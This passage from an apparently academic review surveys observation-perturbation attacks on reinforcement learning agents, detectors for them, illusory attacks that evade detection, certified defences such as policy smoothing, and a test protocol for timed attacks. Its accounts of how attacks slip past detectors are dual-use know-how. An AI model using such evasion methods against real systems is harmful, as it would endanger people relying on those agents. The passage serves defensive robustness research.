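With *p* = 5%, the detector catches an attack on five observations 23% of the time and an attack on 500 almost always. With *p* = 99%, it catches even the five-observation attack almost always. Attacking fewer steps therefore helps evade a weak detector but not a strong one. Real checks aren't independent, because a perturbation that goes undetected once may go undetected again on a similar frame, so a long attack is somewhat less likely to be detected than the formula implies.

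But if the detector also wrongly flags 0.1% of unaltered observations, a normal episode of 2,000 frames produces two false alarms on average, and 86% of such episodes produce at least one. A defender who stopped the agent at every alarm would therefore stop most normal episodes. The defender could instead wait for six alarms, and the table shows how often an episode reaches that number.

| Altered observations | Detector catches 5% | Detector catches 99% |
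|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 85% |
| 500 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Five altered observations are now nearly invisible to the weak detector, and they sometimes escape the strong one too.

Waiting for six alarms also takes time, and an alarm helps only if it comes before the harmful action takes effect. In the paddle game, the attack comes at the last two steps. An alarm at the first leaves one step to respond, but after an alarm at the second, the defender has to block that step's action. The sixth alarm would probably come too late or not at all.

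The agent also needs an alternative to acting on an observation that has been flagged as suspicious. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) notes that an agent can skip such observations if it doesn't have to act on every one. A slow warehouse robot might be able to wait for the next image, but a car entering a corner can't.

The defender can use timing as well. If an attacker strikes only when the action preference gap is large, the defender knows which steps to check. Responding only to alarms at the 5% of steps with the largest gaps would cut the expected number of false alarms in 2,000 frames from 2 to 0.1, provided that false alarms are no more common at those steps than at others. The defender could then act on a single alarm.

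### Comparing an observation with a prediction

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a network to predict each frame of a game from earlier frames and actions. Their detector runs the victim's policy on both the predicted frame $\hat{x}_t$ and the received frame $x_t$, and raises an alarm if the action probabilities differ by more than a threshold *H*:

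$$\sum_a \big|\pi(a\mid \hat{x}_t)-\pi(a\mid x_t)\big| > H$$

The comparison happens before the victim acts, so the victim can use the predicted frame instead. A false alarm does little harm if the prediction is good.

They tested the detector on DQN agents in five Atari games, with perturbations of at most 0.003 per pixel. The attacker perturbed each frame with 50% probability in one test and attacked in blocks of 200 frames in another. The detector generally did better than three others from image classification, and acting on predicted frames preserved much of the return even at high attack rates.

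Neither test resembles an attack on a few critical frames, but this detector should work well against such an attack, because it can base its predictions on the unaltered frames before each strike. Lin, Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker who also wants to mislead the prediction network has to start several steps early, which makes the attack longer and easier to spot.

The detector has had mixed results since. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* rebuilt it and tested it in Pong with a perturbation bound of 0.01. The protected agent lost none of its ten games under FGSM, but lost all ten under each of two attacks that reuse one perturbation across many frames. The detector may have failed against these two because a perturbation present in all the earlier frames also affects the prediction, which would be a weakness against sustained attacks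 rather than isolated ones.

### Watching the victim's actions

The same paper introduces a detector called AD³, which monitors the agent's actions rather than the images. During normal play, it records how often each action follows another. It then compares these frequencies with those in the current episode and raises an alarm if the difference stays too large for too long.

AD³ detected all five attacks tested in Pong, without false alarms. But in that game it ignores the first 400 steps, when the frequencies are still unstable, and then analyzes a window of 200 steps. An attacker who needs only a few well-chosen steps could finish before the detector gives a result. In Breakout, some attacked episodes ended after only 112 steps, and the detector was less reliable even with shorter waiting times.

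AD³ also missed some attacks that changed few actions. In Freeway, two attacks on a PPO agent sometimes changed as few as 20% to 30% of the actions, and it caught them in only 50% and 60% of episodes. A timed attack changes far fewer actions. For example, five wrong actions in a 1,000-step episode directly affect at most ten of the 999 pairs of consecutive actions, or about 1%. The paper acknowledges that attackers could evade AD³ by perturbing less often or in only a few states, and leaves defences against this to later work.

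### Measuring how the network responds nearby

An altered observation can also leave traces in how the network responds to further small changes. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, use a cost *J* that is low when the network strongly prefers its chosen action. Their detector takes a small step η in a direction that raises the cost and measures how far the result departs from a straight-line prediction:

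$$\mathcal{L}=J(s+\eta)-\big[J(s)+\nabla_s J(s)\cdot\eta\big]$$

This number is usually negative for normal observations, meaning that the cost curves downward, and tends to be higher for altered ones. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen explain that an attacker searches for a low-cost point near one observation. If the cost still curved steeply downward there, another small change could lower it, so the search would be unlikely to stop. Training, by contrast, adjusts the network over many observations and doesn't search around each one.

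They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of normal observations. Across seven Atari games, it caught at least 99% of FGSM perturbations and 71% to 99% of Carlini-Wagner ones. An attacker who knew about the detector and adapted to it lowered the Carlini-Wagner detection rate to between 38% and 85%. Making a perturbation harder to detect also made it less likely to change the action, so this attacker accepted a loss of up to 10% in the attack's impact.

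In Pong, the detector caught 85% of ordinary Carlini-Wagner perturbations. The next table applies that rate to a 1,250-frame episode, about as long as Kos and Song's.

| Attacked frames | Expected correct alarms | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 12.5 |
| 312 (a quarter) | 265 | 9 |
| 1,250 (all) | 1,063 | 0 |

The detector would almost certainly flag at least one of the five frames, but the extra alarms would be hard to tell from normal variation. If the defender sets the required number of alarms so that about 5% of normal episodes reach it, only about 30% of episodes with five attacked frames would. An attack on a quarter of the frames, the rate Lin and colleagues reported, would be obvious. On these numbers, an attacker would have to limit the attack to a handful of frames to hide it, and cutting the attack rate from 100% to 25% would not help.

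This calculation uses an average detection rate. A timed attacker chooses frames where the victim is unusually confident, and the detector may do better or worse than average on those frames.

### What the existing tests leave out

None of these experiments measured how often a detector catches a timed attack of a few steps. He and colleagues ran two detectors on 1,000 altered observations per attack in each of three Atari games, and the detection rates varied between games. They scored each altered observation separately, which gives a value for *p* but not the chance of noticing an attack during an episode. Havens and colleagues studied something closer to intermittent attacks, using a supervisory agent that switches between learned policies when observations are unexpected. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the attacks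 in that work as coming in specific periods, which differs from attacking a few isolated steps.

There is some theory on the effect of the attack rate. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who takes over a system and feeds its controller false observations from an imperfect model. For each state and action, the controller averages the gap between the value it expected and the value it then observed. It can reliably detect the attack in the long run if

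$$\nu\,\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\bar{\epsilon}$$

Here ν is the long-run attack rate, $\Phi_{\min}$ is the smallest shift in value that the attacker's modelling errors cause, γ is the discount factor and $\bar{\epsilon}$ is an upper limit on the error in the controller's own Q-values. If the attacker attacks at 1% of steps instead of all of them, $\Phi_{\min}$ has to be 100 times as large for the guarantee to hold.

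This supports the claim that rare attacks are harder to detect, but the result applies only to small systems with a finite table of states and to observation periods that grow without limit. Five attacks followed by normal operation have a long-run rate of zero, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. A timed attack could also be more visible than one would expect from ν, because the controller keeps a separate average for each state and action. If an attacker strikes at 1% of steps, always in a state that accounts for 2% of them, half the observations in that state's averages are false. Rani and Franceschetti's simulations used a random walk with 11 positions and tested only continuous attacks.

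### Illusory attacks

An attack can also avoid detection by keeping its false observations consistent with one another. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Illusory Attacks* that the usual observation attacks are detectable because they ignore this consistency. In a 2023 workshop version, Franzmeyer and colleagues traced the problem to inconsistency over time. A small change to each reading may look harmless, but together the readings can describe a physically impossible movement.

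Their definition of detectability covers whole episodes. Let $\rho_0$ be the probability distribution over the sequences of observations and actions that the victim experiences without an attack, and $\rho_\nu$ the distribution under an attack ν (here a strategy, not a rate). An attack is ε-illusory if it lowers the victim's return as much as possible subject to

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_0\,\|\,\rho_\nu)\le\epsilon$$

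The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different two distributions are. Here ε limits that difference rather than the size of a perturbation. If the divergence is zero, the attack is "perfect", and no test on the victim's observations and actions can do better than guessing.

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step game that starts in state A a third of the time and in state B two thirds of the time. The victim sees the state and chooses the matching action, for an average return of 1. An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts the return to 0, but the victim then sees A two thirds of the time, which it could notice over many games. A perfect attacker always lies in state A but only half the time in state B. The victim then sees A a third of the time, as it would without an attack, but the attack does less damage, cutting the return to 1/6 rather than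 0.

They then attacked agents in four simulated control tasks. A detector trained on normal episodes gave each step an anomaly score, and a second rule accumulated the scores over the episode. They set the threshold to flag about 3% of normal episodes. The table compares a conventional learned attack on every observation with a learned ε-illusory attack under the same perturbation bound.

| Task | Return without attack | Conventional: detected | Conventional: return | Illusory: detected | Illusory: return |
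|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | 100% | −1,387 | 3.6% | −980 |
| CartPole | 500 | 100% | 9 | 3.7% | 11 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | 100% | −1,644 | 0% | −241 |
| Hopper | 958 | 96% | −762 | 1.6% | −261 |

The illusory attack did less damage in every task, but the detector flagged it about as rarely as it flagged normal episodes, or more rarely. The 0% detection rate in HalfCheetah suggests that the false observations were more predictable than real ones, so a detector that also looked for unusually low anomaly scores might catch them. The attacker also had major advantages. It knew how the environment moves from one state to the next, and Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted ε to the detector's sensitivity in each task.

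Ten people also watched short videos of Pendulum and CartPole. They marked 34% of the normal videos as suspicious, 32% of those with illusory attacks, and more than 80% of those with either of two conventional attacks.

### One altered frame or a continuous deception

Illusory attacks aim to keep the sequence of observations consistent, which is harder when only a few isolated steps are attacked. Each false observation has to fit the true observations before and after it, so five isolated changes create ten places where the sequence may be inconsistent. A coherent deception that begins partway through an episode creates one such place at the start, and another if it ends before the episode does. One that lasts the whole episode may create none.

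The perfect attacks in the four control tasks worked this way. The attacker replaced the first observation with its equally likely mirror image, then replaced every later observation with a simulation of what the victim would have seen from that start. In a system without randomness, where the victim can observe everything, the first observation and the victim's actions determine all later observations, so any isolated change would contradict an exact prediction. Randomness, sensor noise and hidden information make isolated changes easier to conceal.

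Sun and colleagues compared two versions of their attack. The one described earlier redraws individual frames to fit the true history and shows the victim true frames in between. The other maintains an imagined sequence, in which a car may already have passed a pedestrian crossing that is actually still ahead of it. The researchers point out that the first version can make objects vanish abruptly, while a single true frame can expose the second. The table compares average returns under the imagined sequence with the earlier quarter-rate results for undefended DQN agents.

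| Task | No attack | Isolated changes | Imagined sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −20.8 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 19.6 | 6.2 |
| AirSim (driving) | 40.3 | 20.8 | 10.0 |
| Doom | 75.4 | 55.0 | −326.0 |

The imagined sequence did more damage, but it isn't a timed attack in the sense of attacking only a limited number of time steps. The attacker has to control the victim's observations throughout, because it keeps generating false frames between the misleading ones to sustain the sequence.

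Sun and colleagues measured stealth only for attacks at every step. In Freeway, they measured how far brightness had to move to turn each frame into the next. The average, in thousandths, was 0.89 for the version that redraws frames to fit the true history, 0.84 for the imagined sequence and 0.81 for a conventional attack that changed each pixel by at most one brightness step. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs. A tiny perturbation can therefore leave the visible movement almost unchanged, so a detector that compares only pixels may miss it. The visual foresight detector has a better chance because it compares the actions the agent would take on the observed and predicted frames, and an attacker must change the action to do any harm.

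## Defences, and how to test an agent against timed attacks

Researchers have designed most defences against altered observations to resist attackers who act at every step. A proof that a defence works against every attacker within a given perturbation bound also covers timed attacks, but a good score against one attack is weak evidence that the defence will stop another.

### What a guarantee covers

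Suppose a proof shows that an agent's expected return stays above $\underline{R}$ whatever an attacker does, as long as no observation changes by more than ε. Let $\mathcal{A}(\epsilon)$ be the set of all attackers within that bound, and $\mathcal{T}_\Gamma(\epsilon)$ those among them who alter at most Γ observations. Then

$$\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{T}_\Gamma(\epsilon)} \mathbb{E}_\nu[R]\;\ge\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{A}(\epsilon)} \mathbb{E}_\nu[R]\;\ge\;\underline{R}$$

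because an attacker who may change every observation may also leave most of them alone. For a victim that acts on its current observation alone, this holds even if the timed attacker keeps count of its attacks. Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who looks only at the current state, but that leaves no gap, because with only a per-step limit the best attack on a fixed victim needs no memory.

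An agent that survives one every-step attack may still fail against another, or against a timed attack. Zhang and colleagues attacked a PPO agent on the walking task Walker2d, always with the same perturbation bound. Its average return was 4,620 without an attack, 4,480 under random noise, 4,589 under an attack guided by the agent's own value estimate, and 4,469 under one that pushed each action as far as possible from the usual one. A fourth attack, which first learned a Q-function for the victim's policy, cut the return to 914. A tester who had tried only the first three would have called this agent robust. An every-step attack can also be weaker than a timed one, as the corridor example showed.

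A per-step guarantee fails against an attacker whose limit applies to the total change across frames. Suppose the attacker has a total $L_2$ budget of 1 for 100 frames. Spread evenly, this allows a change of 0.1 per frame, so an agent with a guarantee for changes up to 0.1 is safe. But the attacker can also use the whole budget on one frame, changing it by 1, which is ten times the change the guarantee covers.

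Partial guarantees can also leave an agent exposed to timed attacks. Some methods can prove, for a given observation, that no perturbation within the bound changes the agent's action. Zhang and colleagues report the share of actions for which this proof succeeds. If it succeeds at 99% of the steps in a 1,000-step episode, ten steps have no guarantee, and a timed attacker may need only one or two of them.

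### Smoother policies and learned opponents

In their framework, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, Zhang and colleagues proved that an attacker can do only limited damage if the policy reacts similarly to the true observation and to every permitted substitute. Let *D* be the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the action probabilities for the true observation and for a permitted substitute. This distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. If $\tilde V$ is the state value under the best attack and $r_{\max}$ the largest absolute reward, then in every state

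$$V(s)-\tilde V(s)\;\le\;2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] r_{\max}\,D$$

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the right side is about 19,800*D*. Discounted returns then lie between −100 and 100, so the bound is informative only if *D* is below about 1%. A DQN agent always takes its highest-valued action, so *D* is either 0 or 1, and the bound is useless if a permitted perturbation changes the action in even one state.

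The theorem mainly served to motivate a training penalty. For DQN, the penalty applies when a permitted perturbation of the observation brings another action's Q-value close to or above that of the original choice. For PPO and DDPG, it grows with how far a perturbation can move the chosen action. The theorem concerns the worst state, but training sums the penalty over sampled states. A critical state that the agent rarely visits therefore carries little weight in training, even though a timed attacker might wait for that state.

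The results were a large advance in 2020. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes, with ten-step PGD attacks on every frame and ε = 1/255.

| Game | Ordinary DQN: no attack | Ordinary DQN: attack | With penalty: no attack | With penalty: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,245 | 1,006 |

The penalty for these agents was estimated by gradient search, and Zhang and colleagues could not certify any of the agents' actions. The perfect score in Pong therefore shows that the agents withstood one attack, but does not guarantee that they would withstand others. A second version of the method bounds the network's outputs over the whole set of permitted observations, which certification requires.

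*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) replaced the penalty with a learned attacker. Training alternates between teaching the attacker to minimise a fixed agent's return and teaching the agent to maximise its return against the fixed attacker. This is closer to the timed-attack problem because the attacker learns from whole episodes. If the permitted set includes the true observation, the attacker can also learn to leave some steps unperturbed. However, the number of attacked steps is not limited, and the agent's robustness is limited by the attackers it trained against. Sun and colleagues describe such methods as computationally demanding and unable to scale to image inputs.

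McMahan and colleagues explain that training against a known attack isn't enough, because attackers can switch methods or misrepresent their method to lure the defender into a bad policy. They define the best defence as the policy with the highest return once the attacker has responded to it as harmfully as possible. Unlike the best attack, even an approximately best defence is NP-hard to find when the attacker can alter observations, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. The best defence also generally needs memory, since earlier observations help reveal the true state.

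### Certificates for a whole episode

Policy smoothing is the defence whose guarantee best matches an attacker who saves up for the right moment. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation, in training and in use. They limit the attacker's total $L_2$ perturbation over the episode to *B*. If the noisy agent reaches a given return with probability *p* when nobody attacks it, then under any such attack it still does so with probability at least

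$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The agent may take wrong actions along the way, because the guarantee concerns only the final return. A proof that required every action to stay the same would be lost after one harmless change, such as a wrong move in Pong while the ball is far away.

We can convert the formula into a number of attacked frames. Changing all 7,056 pixels of an 84 × 84 image by ε gives an $L_2$ size of 84ε, and doing so in Γ frames gives a total $L_2$ size of $84\epsilon\sqrt{\Gamma}$. The next table applies this to a hypothetical agent that wins 99% of unattacked games with σ = 0.3, and an attacker with ε = 1/255.

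| Attacked frames | Total $L_2$ size | Guaranteed chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 89% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 55% |
| 10 | 1.04 | 13% |
| 100 | 3.29 | about 0% |

A certificate of this kind can therefore be useful against an attack on a few frames but useless against an attack on every step with the same ε. The certificate also covers agents that read several frames at once. Kumar and colleagues count each perturbation once, when the frame arrives, and leave it in place for as long as the agent uses that frame.

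In the proof's worst case, the attacker uses the whole budget to change a single number in the first observation. The bound is tight, meaning that some combination of game and policy reaches it, so nobody can improve the formula without assuming something about the game. Allowing for this worst case makes the certificates less useful in longer games. Kumar and colleagues certified a version of Pong that ends after one point, usually about 100 steps, and found that the certificates did not scale to the full game. The formula also has to hold for games in which one early frame decides all the points, which is not true of Pong.

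Kumar and colleagues also tested a timed attack on DQN agents, which attacked only when the resulting action's Q-value would be below the best action's by more than a threshold. In one-point Pong and CartPole, undefended agents did worse under this attack than the minimum guaranteed for smoothed agents under any attack with the same total perturbation. The smoothed agents did much better than their guarantee against an adapted version of the attack, but it's unclear whether the guarantee was too low or the attack too weak.

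### Defence studies from 2025 and 2026

Schott and colleagues, whose narrow bridge appeared earlier, adapt the strength of training attacks to each situation. Attacks that are too strong at a critical point leave the agent with nothing to learn from. Their method therefore tries to keep a fraction α of the possible return within reach. Let $Q^{\text{clean}}$ be the best achievable value without an attack and $Q^{\text{worst}}$ the best achievable value under the worst permitted attack. An attack qualifies if an agent adapted to it can still achieve

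$$Q \;\ge\; Q^{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,\big(Q^{\text{clean}}-Q^{\text{worst}}\big)$$

If the ordinary value is 100 and the worst-case value is 0, α = 0.6 gives a weighted value of 60. A larger α also makes the agent less likely to take detours. At 0.6, a safer route that lowers the ordinary return by 10 points has to raise the worst-case return by roughly 15 to be worth taking.

In practice, a network estimates the return for each attack strength, and the training procedure usually picks a strength that satisfies the condition. Schott and colleagues retrained a SAC agent on HalfCheetah this way for 30 million steps. Agents trained at one constant strength were robust mainly at that strength, and agents trained at random strengths coped with a wider range. The agent trained with α = 0.6 did better than both at every strength tested, and with no attack. These results come from three training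 runs per setting on one task.

The evaluation kept the strength of each attack constant and did not limit the number of attacked steps, so it did not test timed attacks. This gap matters for this method in particular because training weakens the perturbations where the agent has to cross a bridge, so that the crossing stays possible. A timed attacker would use its full strength there, and the agent would have had the least practice against it.

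*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) examines a defence in which the agent keeps a set of possible true states consistent with its observations and past actions. For each action, the agent finds the lowest Q-value over this set, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. Suppose three states are possible, and moving forward is worth 9, 9 or −10 in them while waiting is worth 2 in each. Moving forward has the higher average, but the agent waits because moving forward could be worth −10.

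The original method uses this worst-case rule both to learn Q-values and to act. Venkatesh and colleagues separated the two uses by training agents with and without worst-case learning targets, then letting each agent act with or without the worst-case rule. Their main test was a 5 × 5 grid with a reward of 10 at one cell, a penalty of 10 at another, and a penalty of 1 per step for up to 1,000 steps. The attacker could report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. They trained 21 attackers and counted no attack as a 22nd condition. The table gives average returns over 500 agents per row.

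| Learning | Rule for acting | No attack | Attackers trained against this rule | Worst of 22 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ordinary | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Attacked data, ordinary targets | ordinary | 7 | −564 | −950 |
| Attacked data, ordinary targets | worst-case | −732 | −611 | −848 |
| Attacked data, worst-case targets | ordinary | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Attacked data, worst-case targets | worst-case | −687 | −435 | −744 |

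Most of the protection came from the rule for acting. Training on attacked data without that rule made little difference. But the protection severely hurt performance on this small grid, where the agent usually still considered three or four cells possible and became too cautious to reach the goal. With worst-case learning and acting, 268 of the 500 agents had their worst result when nobody was attacking them.

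The method did much better in other environments. On a continuous version of the grid, ordinary agents averaged −18.1 against attackers trained to beat them, while agents with the worst-case rule averaged 1.3 and lost little when not attacked. In CartPole, the rule kept an ordinary network at the maximum score of 500 without retraining, both under random noise and under a random search for harmful perturbations.

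All the attackers on the small grid could skip steps by reporting the true cell. But there was no limit on how many steps they could attack, so the results can't show how many attacked steps the defence withstands.

Sun and colleagues tested defended agents with a timed attack, the quarter-rate version of their image-redrawing attack. The table compares it with the same attack applied at every step. The first three defences train the network so that its decisions are less sensitive to perturbations. The last two use an image generator to remove perturbations, and DP-DQN also uses a cautious policy. Without an attack, an undefended DQN agent scores 21.0 in Pong, 34.1 in Freeway and 75.4 in Doom.

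| Agent | Pong: every step | Pong: quarter | Freeway: every step | Freeway: quarter | Doom: every step | Doom: quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 1.2 | 19.6 | −354 | 55 |
| SA-DQN (Zhang and colleagues' penalty) | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 27.6 | −375 | 62 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 26.8 | −300 | −38 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | −20.0 | 10.2 | 20.8 | −335 | 61 |
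| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −9.2 | 21.8 | 28.0 | −116 | 64 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | −9.8 | 22.0 | 31.0 | −185 | 65 |

In Pong, the timed attack completely defeated the type of penalised agent that had kept a perfect score in 2020. Redrawing an image can change it far more than ε allows, so this result does not contradict any theorem. In Freeway, bounded attacks on every frame barely affected DP-DQN, which still scored 28.5 to 30.8 points when each pixel could change by up to 15 brightness steps.

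The defences helped more in Freeway, where the quarter-rate attack lowered an undefended agent's score by 14.5 points but left DMBP only 3.1 points below that agent's unattacked score. Doom is harder to judge because the quarter-rate attack did little to most agents and the WocaR result varied by about 200 points between runs. The comparison also lacks the defended agents' scores without an attack, so the defences themselves may have caused some of the losses. Sun and colleagues did not run the same attack at random steps, which would show how much the timing contributed.

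### A test for timed attacks

A useful test plots the agent's return against the attack budget, for example at 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 attacked steps and at every step. Two agents that score the same when attacked at every step can have very different curves, since one may fail after two perturbations and the other only after 200.

At each budget, the tester needs several runs on the same agent with the same perturbation bound:

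- the timed attack;
- the same perturbation method at an equal number of random steps;
- the same method in runs of consecutive steps as long as the timed attacker's, but starting at random times;
- random noise at the steps the timed attacker chose.

Comparing the timed attack with the random runs measures how much choosing the moment adds, and comparing it with noise at the same steps measures how much calculating the perturbation adds. Noise alone is a poor test because, as *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* found, both ordinary Atari agents and agents trained against attacks withstood random perturbations but had lower returns under calculated ones.

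The best possible attacker never does worse with a larger budget, so if the agent's measured return rises with the budget, the attacker is poor or the test used too few episodes. The tester can correct for a poor attacker by reusing the best attack found at any smaller budget.

Test results should include the worst case as well as the average, across both attackers and episodes. On the small grid, three attackers were trained the same way from different starting points, and the average returns of ordinary agents under them had a standard deviation of 158. Testing with only one of these attackers could have been very misleading. Picking the worst of many attackers tends to overstate the damage, because the lowest of several noisy averages is partly bad luck. Choosing the attacker on one set of episodes and measuring the damage on another avoids this bias. Tests also need enough episodes, because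 an agent that survives all 20 attacked episodes could still have a true failure rate as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

An agent should also be tested against attackers that know its defence. Venkatesh and colleagues first trained attackers that saw only the true state, and the agent that assumed the worst case in both learning and acting averaged −159 against them. When the attackers could also see which states the agent considered possible, its average fell to −435. Testing with PGD alone would have made ordinary agents look robust on the study's continuous grid, where they kept 4.06 of their usual 4.08 points under PGD but scored far worse against learned attackers.

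Finally, the tester should report the number of attacked steps as well as the attack rate. Suppose an attacker perturbs ten steps in each of two episodes. In the first, the victim falls at step 50, so the attack rate is 20%. In the second, it survives all 1,000 steps, so the rate is 1%. The successful attack therefore looks 20 times as intensive, even though both perturbed the same number of steps. The combined rate also depends on how it is calculated, since averaging the two rates gives 10.5%, while dividing the 20 attacked steps by the 1,050 total steps gives 1.9%.

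The rate can also be misleadingly low, because an attack that traps the victim in a loop lengthens the episode. Limiting the rate instead of the count causes a similar problem. Under Sun and colleagues' rule, the attacker may use up to 100 attacks in an episode of 400 steps and up to 500 in one of 2,000, so a defence that keeps the agent alive for longer also faces more attacks. Reporting the number of attacked steps, the length of the episode and the return together avoids these problems.

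### The cost of a defence, and protecting only critical moments

Some defences sharply reduce an agent's return when there is no attack. When Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents on Hopper with the simplest defence, attacking them at half of all training steps, the return without an attack fell from 3,168 to 174. Their own penalty reduced the unattacked return only slightly in most tasks, and on Humanoid, a hard task with 376 inputs, it raised that return from 5,271 to 6,624. A defence can also avoid any loss of return if the agent has a route outside the attacker's reach. In McMahan and colleagues' lava grid, a victim that knew which regions the attacker could reach walked between them and kept its full return of 3.

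The worst-case rule also slows the agent down. Each decision took 6.8 times as long as ordinary acting on the small grid and 34 times as long in CartPole. The CartPole decision still took only 1.14 milliseconds, but that agent checks just 16 combinations, two values for each of four inputs. With eight inputs it would have to check 256, and for an image this kind of search is impossible.

If only a few steps decide an episode, protecting only those steps should take fewer resources than protecting every step. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that the agent use the worst-case rule only when it considers many states possible or its best actions have similar Q-values, and act normally otherwise. The second condition suits random errors, which mostly change decisions between actions with similar values. Timed attackers often strike when one action is clearly better than another, so the agent might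 leave those steps unprotected.

Reversing the condition wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the agent would compute the condition from an observation that the attacker may have altered. A perturbation that makes a wrong action look right could also make a critical moment look unimportant. The agent could check every state it considers possible before deciding whether a moment is critical, but that check takes about as much computation as the worst-case rule. A trigger that needs less computation would have to rely on something the attacker can't alter, such as a second sensor or a map of dangerous corners.

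In the paddle game, an attacker can get around a defence that protects only the last few steps. Two attacks, at steps 19 and 20, normally cause a miss. If a perfect defence protects step 20, the attacker can strike at steps 17, 18 and 19 instead. The paddle is then three units away, and the one correct move at step 20 leaves it two units away, which is still a miss. The attacker needs one more attack for each further step protected at the end, and the victim is safe only when the defence covers the last ten of the 20 steps. Spreading the protection out can work better in other games, but the tester has to let the attacker adapt to the protected steps before concluding that attacks on the other steps are harmless.
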